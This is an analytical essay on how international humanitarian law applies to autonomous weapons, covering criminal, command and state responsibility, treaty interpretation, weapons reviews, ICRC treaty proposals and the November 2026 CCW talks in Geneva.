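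At the Asser Institute (2023) conference that Zwanenburg helped organize, Noam Lubell of the University of Essex was to give the keynote on whether human judgment is a legal requirement. The treaty text suggests a partial answer. Article 57 addresses those who "plan or decide upon an attack", so a person must make the judgment, but it does not require a separate judgment for each target. Boutin would shift part of that judgment to the people who design, test and buy the system, well before the decision Roorda treats as central. She does not think operators can meaningfully supervise a complex data-driven weapon once it is in use.

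### Who answers for the milk tanker?

Suppose a commander sends an autonomous weapon over a stretch of road for one hour before dawn to destroy army fuel tankers. The weapon has done well in tests, and three nights of drone footage show only military traffic. During that hour, a dairy driver takes an unusual detour along the road, and the weapon mistakes his milk tanker for a fuel tanker and kills him.

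Zwanenburg and colleagues warned that users may be criminally responsible for war crimes if agents lead to violations of IHL. But as Boutin sets out, a direct perpetrator must intend the consequences or be aware of them. This commander meant to hit fuel tankers and had no idea a milk tanker was coming. He committed no war crime, and if he did everything feasible to check, he probably did not violate IHL either. The outcome is terrible for the driver's family, but autonomy did not create this gap in responsibility, because a pilot who made the same honest mistake would be in the same legal position.

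The case is different if test reports show that the weapon confuses milk and fuel tankers one time in ten, and the commander, who has read them and knows about the dairy, launches at delivery time anyway. He doesn't want to kill the driver, but he accepts the risk. The launch very likely breaches the duty to take precautions. Whether it is also a crime may depend on the court. The Statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, and knowing of a one-in-ten risk probably isn't enough. This is the serious version of the argument that nobody may be liable, and Boutin agrees that convicting operators could be very difficult under current law. She also reports a reply by Marta Bo, a scholar of international criminal law, that recklessness may be enough under Additional Protocol I and the case law of the Yugoslavia tribunal. On that view, a court could convict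 someone who foresaw and accepted the risk of attacking civilians.

Suppliers are even harder to hold responsible. According to the 2005 paper, someone who facilitates a war crime by providing the means may also be criminally responsible under the Court's Statute. But the Statute requires that he act for the purpose of facilitating the crime, and there has to be a crime to facilitate. A manufacturer who sold the weapon in good faith would not be criminally responsible in either version of the case.

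Command responsibility covers superiors who had effective control over subordinates, knew of their crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. Under the Court's Statute, it is also enough that a military commander should have known. The doctrine fits the milk tanker case badly, because the weapon is not a subordinate who commits crimes, and the officer who launched it may not have committed one either. Boutin mentions proposals to apply it to superiors who set no proper limits on deployment or neglect to find out how a system performs. The doctrine better fits a general who keeps authorizing launches after reading five reports of burnt-out milk tankers, but by then a prosecutor could perhaps charge him directly, since he knows what the weapon does.

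State responsibility has the lowest threshold. It generally requires no guilty mind, and Boutin notes that it requires no damage either, only a breach attributable to the state. She thinks attribution is difficult when an operator has too little control over what happens. That seems manageable where a soldier launched the weapon, because Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a state responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces. A state can also be in breach before any attack, for instance if it buys a system without verifying that its forces can use it lawfully. The state would therefore be responsible in the reckless version of the case even if the commander went unpunished, though in the honest version there may be no breach at all.

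Zwanenburg and colleagues wrote that more automation on the Vincennes would merely have shifted "the dilemmas" from the captain and crew to the designers. This passage concerns who has to make the hard choices. They mention criminal responsibility only in their introduction, where they speak of users and of people who provide the means. Boutin thinks a programmer who deliberately builds a weapon to violate IHL could certainly be liable, but that in other cases prosecuting developers would probably amount to scapegoating, because they are far from the battlefield and most failures have several causes. She considers civil liability under national law more appropriate. Designers can therefore end up making the hard choices while criminal liability stays, if anywhere, with the commander.

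Roorda replies to the worry about a gap that wrongdoers escape punishment with other weapons too, and that critics should direct their concern at criminal law, at states that reject international courts, and at military secrecy. He is right about the honest mistake, but his reply works less well when the relevant knowledge is scattered among several people. The engineer knows how often the weapon confuses tankers, the tester knows in what weather it does so, and the commander knows there is a dairy on the road. A prosecutor who has to prove what one person knew may find that no single person knew enough. The directives that the workshop recommended could therefore matter for liability as well as control, because a commander who has signed an order stating the error rate can't later claim that nobody told him. The brief's summary does not make this point about liability.

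## Is existing law enough, or are new rules needed?

An army can tighten its own rules of engagement, but those rules do not bind its enemies or allies. Only international law can bind them all, and lawyers disagree about whether it needs to change. In their 2024 chapter, van de Put and Zwanenburg sort the new technologies used in Ukraine by how much the law would have to adapt to each.

Some technologies require almost no adaptation of existing law. Russia's Kinzhal missile flies at more than five times the speed of sound. That speed may affect how early a state can claim to be acting in self-defence, but the rules on what an attacker may target are the same as for a slower missile. The two authors see the naval drones that Ukraine sent against the Russian fleet at Sevastopol in April 2023 as successors to the fire ships of 1588. States have simply treated these drones as weapons.

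Existing law is harder to apply to cyber operations. In January 2023, malware called CaddyWiper deleted information held by Ukrinform, a Ukrainian news agency. IHL prohibits attacks on civilian objects, but states disagree about whether data is an "object". Denmark and Israel say it is not, while Germany and Norway say that at least some data is. States also disagree about whether an operation that causes no physical damage can be an "attack", which Additional Protocol I defines as an act of violence. If data is not an object, or deleting it is not an attack, the prohibition does not protect the agency's files. Van de Put and Zwanenburg think states can settle both questions by interpreting existing law.

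For other technologies, new rules may be needed. The authors warn that these categories can overlap, as their own example of biometrics shows. They think existing privacy law can deal with the fingerprints and other data that Russia collects from Ukrainians in its "filtration camps", but they also use the example to show that states may have to interpret the duty to "respect" protected persons. They expect calls for new rules on cyber operations, too, if states keep disagreeing.

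### The tools of interpretation

Van de Put and Zwanenburg start from the International Court of Justice's 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. The Court rejected some states' argument that answering the question put to it would amount to making law, and held that IHL applies to all weapons, "those of the past, those of the present and those of the future". IHL therefore covers weapons that its drafters did not foresee, but it may not settle whether using them is lawful. In the same opinion, the Court could not say definitively whether a state might lawfully use nuclear weapons when its own survival was at stake.

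Lawyers use the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties to work out what a treaty rule means for a new weapon. They must read the rule in good faith and give its words their ordinary meaning, in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. They also take into account how the parties have since applied the treaty.

IHL also has the Martens clause, which appears with small variations in several treaties. Under the version in Additional Protocol I, people not covered by any treaty rule are still protected by custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Lawyers disagree about what the clause does. Some think it helps to interpret unclear rules. Van de Put and Zwanenburg quote a trial chamber of the Yugoslavia tribunal, which held that judges must at least refer to those principles whenever a rule is not rigorous or precise enough. If that is all the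 clause does, it cannot ban a weapon by itself.

The two authors do not apply these tools to autonomous weapons, but a lawyer could use them to interpret Article 57 of the Protocol, which leaves the decision to attack to a person. The question is whether one decision can cover an hour of strikes that nobody approves individually. In its ordinary meaning, an "attack" could consist of several strikes. The treaty's purpose, which includes protecting civilians, suggests that the decision covers only strikes the commander could foresee and assess. State practice also suggests a limit. According to the ICRC's 2026 position paper, armed forces already use autonomous weapons, but typically against missiles, radars and warships, and mostly where there are no civilians. That practice supports letting one decision cover a series of strikes at sea, but offers little support for doing so in a city. If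 doubt remains, the Martens clause favours protection.

That seems a sensible result, but another lawyer could give more weight to practice and less to purpose. Van de Put and Zwanenburg acknowledge that where states disagree, no interpretation is authoritative. Global Issues' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023) makes the same point about autonomous weapons, noting that without a specific agreement, states can differ on how the general rules apply. Van de Put and Zwanenburg also acknowledge two other problems. A reading that suits one technology may cause trouble elsewhere. For example, a state that calls data an "object" to protect hospital records may also outlaw wiping a propaganda website. And some readings stretch the law to its limit.

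### What the chapter claims about AI weapons

Van de Put and Zwanenburg give military AI, particularly weapons that use it, as one example in their discussion of new rules. They think the war in Ukraine pushes states both towards and away from such rules. The war has shown that AI is militarily valuable, which makes governments reluctant to limit it and may partly explain why Russia has been seen as frustrating the talks on autonomous weapons. But it has also shown that the risks already exist and made them clearer, which weakens the argument that states need more time to study them.

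When to regulate is a separate question. A government may prefer to wait until it understands a technology, because acting sooner could produce bad rules or block something useful. The opposing approach relies on the precautionary principle and holds that waiting may allow irreparable harm. States that use a weapon also tend to invest in it, and then have more to lose from a ban. Van de Put and Zwanenburg set out both approaches without choosing between them. Governments that wait would get their evidence from the weapon's use in fighting, but that use also makes armies less willing to give it up.

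None of this commits Zwanenburg to supporting a new treaty. In the section on new rules, he and van de Put write that a technology belongs in the group it covers because someone is calling for new rules, not because of any "innate characteristic". They also discuss thermobaric weapons there, which kill by blast and heat, because some campaigners want to ban them, although governments have shown little interest. On this definition, anyone who puts AI weapons in the group is saying that some states and campaigners want new rules for them.

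The chapter's introduction and conclusion define the group differently. In the introduction, it consists of technologies that may *require* new rules, and in the conclusion, of those that existing law may not adequately address even when interpreted. Putting AI weapons in the group on that definition implies that the law probably has a gap. The political definition fits the passage on AI weapons better, since that passage doesn't identify a rule that fails. The authors also say at the outset that they do not aim to recommend how states should deal with particular technologies. Still, a reader of the conclusion alone could easily think they had found existing law inadequate.

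### Zwanenburg's own preference

In the 2022 interview with the University of Amsterdam, Zwanenburg agreed that regulation lags behind military technology. He found this partly understandable, because people have to know what something is before they can make proper agreements about it. The lag makes planning harder for "benevolent" armed forces, which can't be sure which rules to follow, while "malicious powers" can exploit the gaps.

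Zwanenburg described two main remedies, interpreting existing law and making new rules, and said it is difficult to get states to agree on either. He placed non-binding directives between the two. These are political agreements that states sometimes turn into rules later. One example is the set of guiding principles on autonomous weapons that the CCW's parties adopted in 2019. They affirm that IHL applies to these weapons, but hardly anyone disputes that, so such agreements may settle little.

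Zwanenburg said that he focuses mainly on interpretation, but this describes his research and doesn't imply that he thinks interpretation is always enough. He hoped the war in Ukraine would make people think harder about how the rules should apply "and perhaps new rules", though he doubted that anyone could easily get the United States and Russia to negotiate with each other.

He also called the blinding laser the only military technology that states have banned in advance. The ICRC also counts the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 on exploding bullets among the bans that came before armies had widely developed and used a weapon. He may have overstated the point, but his explanation of the laser ban matters more. He said that American development was well advanced, but states didn't think they needed the weapon for military purposes. Few armies would say that of autonomous weapons. The laser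 ban therefore shows that states can ban a weapon early, but it is a poor guide to whether they will ban one they want.

### What a weapons review can settle

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. In this review, before any commander gets the weapon, the government has to decide whether existing law can deal with it.

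A review can rule out weapons that would break the law however they are used. The ICRC thinks some autonomous weapons may fall into this category, because IHL already prohibits weapons that nobody can reliably direct at a specific military objective. It worries most about opaque systems, such as those that keep learning after activation, because users can't understand or predict what they will do. Reviewers can also set conditions on a weapon's use. If tests show that an anti-tank weapon sometimes mistakes combine harvesters for tanks, reviewers can approve it for open desert but forbid its use over farmland.

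A review cannot decide whether a particular attack is lawful. Reviewers who approve that weapon for the desert don't know whether a family will be camping beside the tanks on the night of the strike, or how much the tanks will matter to the enemy by then, so the commander has to assess both. Reviewers also can't test the weapon for every place and season in which someone may later want to use it, and their findings may no longer hold if its software changes after approval.

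Each state also conducts its own reviews and need not publish them. American and Dutch reviewers could disagree about a weapon that targets oil refineries even if each correctly applied their own government's view of the law. A review therefore can't resolve a disagreement between states about what the rules mean.

### How far others would go

Schmitt and Thurnher think existing law can govern autonomous weapons. Laura Bruun, Marta Bo and Netta Goussac, in a 2023 report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, also start from existing law and ask what it permits, prohibits and requires. They find broad agreement that IHL applies to these weapons, but much less agreement on what it requires of the people who develop and use them. Their approach is close to Zwanenburg's emphasis on interpretation. It is useful whether or not a new treaty is needed, because nobody can tell what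 new rules would add without knowing what existing law already requires.

The two Dutch advisory councils, the AIV and CAVV, went further in 2021, recommending a ban on fully autonomous weapons and regulation of partially autonomous ones. The ban is narrow because any human control takes a system out of their "fully autonomous" category. Suppose an officer draws a box on a map, sets a time limit of an hour and launches a weapon that finds tanks on its own. If the box and the time limit count as control, the ban doesn't cover this weapon, and how tightly its use is restricted depends on the regulations.

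The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants new rules. In a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, it said that international humanitarian law already constrains autonomous weapons but that its rules "do not hold all the answers". The ICRC's 2026 position paper calls for a treaty that would ban two kinds of autonomous weapon: those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain, and those designed or used to target people directly. The treaty would allow other autonomous weapons only against certain types of target, for a limited time and over a limited area, and where no civilians or civilian objects are present. Humans would have to supervise them and be able to intervene and switch them off.

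The paper argues that because the user doesn't know exactly what the weapon will strike, he is legally required to make sure beforehand that every strike it might carry out would be lawful, allowing for any change he could reasonably foresee. He can only do this by limiting what can happen. The ICRC adds that sensors are better suited to objects that are military by nature, such as warships, than to those that become military objectives through use. For example, a sensor can't distinguish a warehouse full of shells from one full of flour.

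The ban on unpredictable weapons would mostly spell out what IHL already implies. The ban on targeting people would be a bigger change, because IHL allows attacks on enemy soldiers and does not generally forbid a weapon just because it selects them by itself. The ICRC's main reason for this ban is that a person's status can change just before a strike, for instance if a soldier surrenders. That is a serious concern, but the ban would also rule out the small drone in Nathan Wood's example, which kills fewer civilians in an enemy command centre than a bomb would. Supporters have to argue either that such drones will rarely work as well as Wood assumes, or that the ban is justified even if some civilians die as a result.

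Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, object to autonomous weapons even if they work perfectly. They accept, for the sake of argument, that machines may be more precise than soldiers and better at following the law. But they point out that IHL permits force against lawful targets without obliging anyone to use it. A soldier who sees an enemy sentry crying over a letter may decide not to shoot, whereas a machine that applies force whenever the law allows will kill him. They argue that the freedom to refrain is essential to human dignity and to the humanitarian ethos behind IHL, so machines that follow every rule could still go against its purpose.

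This is a good reply to anyone who thinks only compliance matters, but it may also count against weapons that are widely accepted. A gunner shelling a position ten kilometres away can't see the letter either, and nobody takes that as a reason to ban artillery. Engineers could also program a machine to hold its fire more often than the law requires, although a setting chosen months earlier is hardly mercy towards this particular sentry. Soldiers can also use their freedom to break the law, so a commander who could use either soldiers or machines would have to weigh the sentries his soldiers might spare against the civilians they might kill in anger or panic.

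Shany and Shereshevsky find some support for a requirement of meaningful human control in the general principles of IHL, and more in human rights law. They suggest that human rights law might even take priority on concerns that the drafters of IHL didn't foresee. In his interview, Zwanenburg described similar work on which rules apply when two bodies of law overlap. His example was a military astronaut, whom an enemy could take prisoner under the law of war but whom space law protects as a representative of humanity. Shany and Shereshevsky also think effective regulation is more likely in the short run if lawyers can derive it from existing law.

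### The talks in late 2026

Formal expert talks had been held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2017, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for opening negotiations on an agreement. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that, before the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026, Brazil and six other countries proposed opening those negotiations. But the CCW works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision. Chronicle.lu's *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

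The conference ended early on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. The agreement left open whether the instrument would be binding. The Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called the deal a significant achievement, while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how the text changed during the week. His account is the most detailed, but it is partisan because he works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. The original proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, the draft suggested that the protocol would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add new rules only "where necessary". At about two on Saturday morning, the text still contained the word "negotiate"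 and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three both were gone.

The argument over "clarify" suggests that the choice between existing law and new rules is less stark than it sounds. A protocol that only codified existing law would still give states a single reading that binds everyone who joins, which interpretation alone can't do. A government that sincerely believes existing law is sufficient should have little to fear from writing down what it means. But it may suspect that others will use the drafting to add new restrictions, or it may prefer to keep the law vague.

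In 2022, Zwanenburg worried about how to get the United States and Russia to negotiate together. Both took part in the Geneva talks, but that didn't help. Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty will have to pursue it elsewhere. The treaties on anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions are precedents. States concluded both outside the CCW, and van de Put and Zwanenburg credit civil society with an important role in bringing governments to negotiate. Neither the United States nor Russia joined either treaty. A treaty on autonomous weapons made in the same way could be much stricter than anything the CCW is likely to produce, but it would not bind the countries that most want to build the weapons.

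Even a strict treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover the decision-support software that Zwanenburg and his co-authors worried about in 2005. The ICRC's position paper leaves out such systems, and the CCW talks are about weapons. If an officer orders a strike because a program left a bakery off his screen, lawyers will probably still have to judge him by interpreting Additional Protocol I of 1977.
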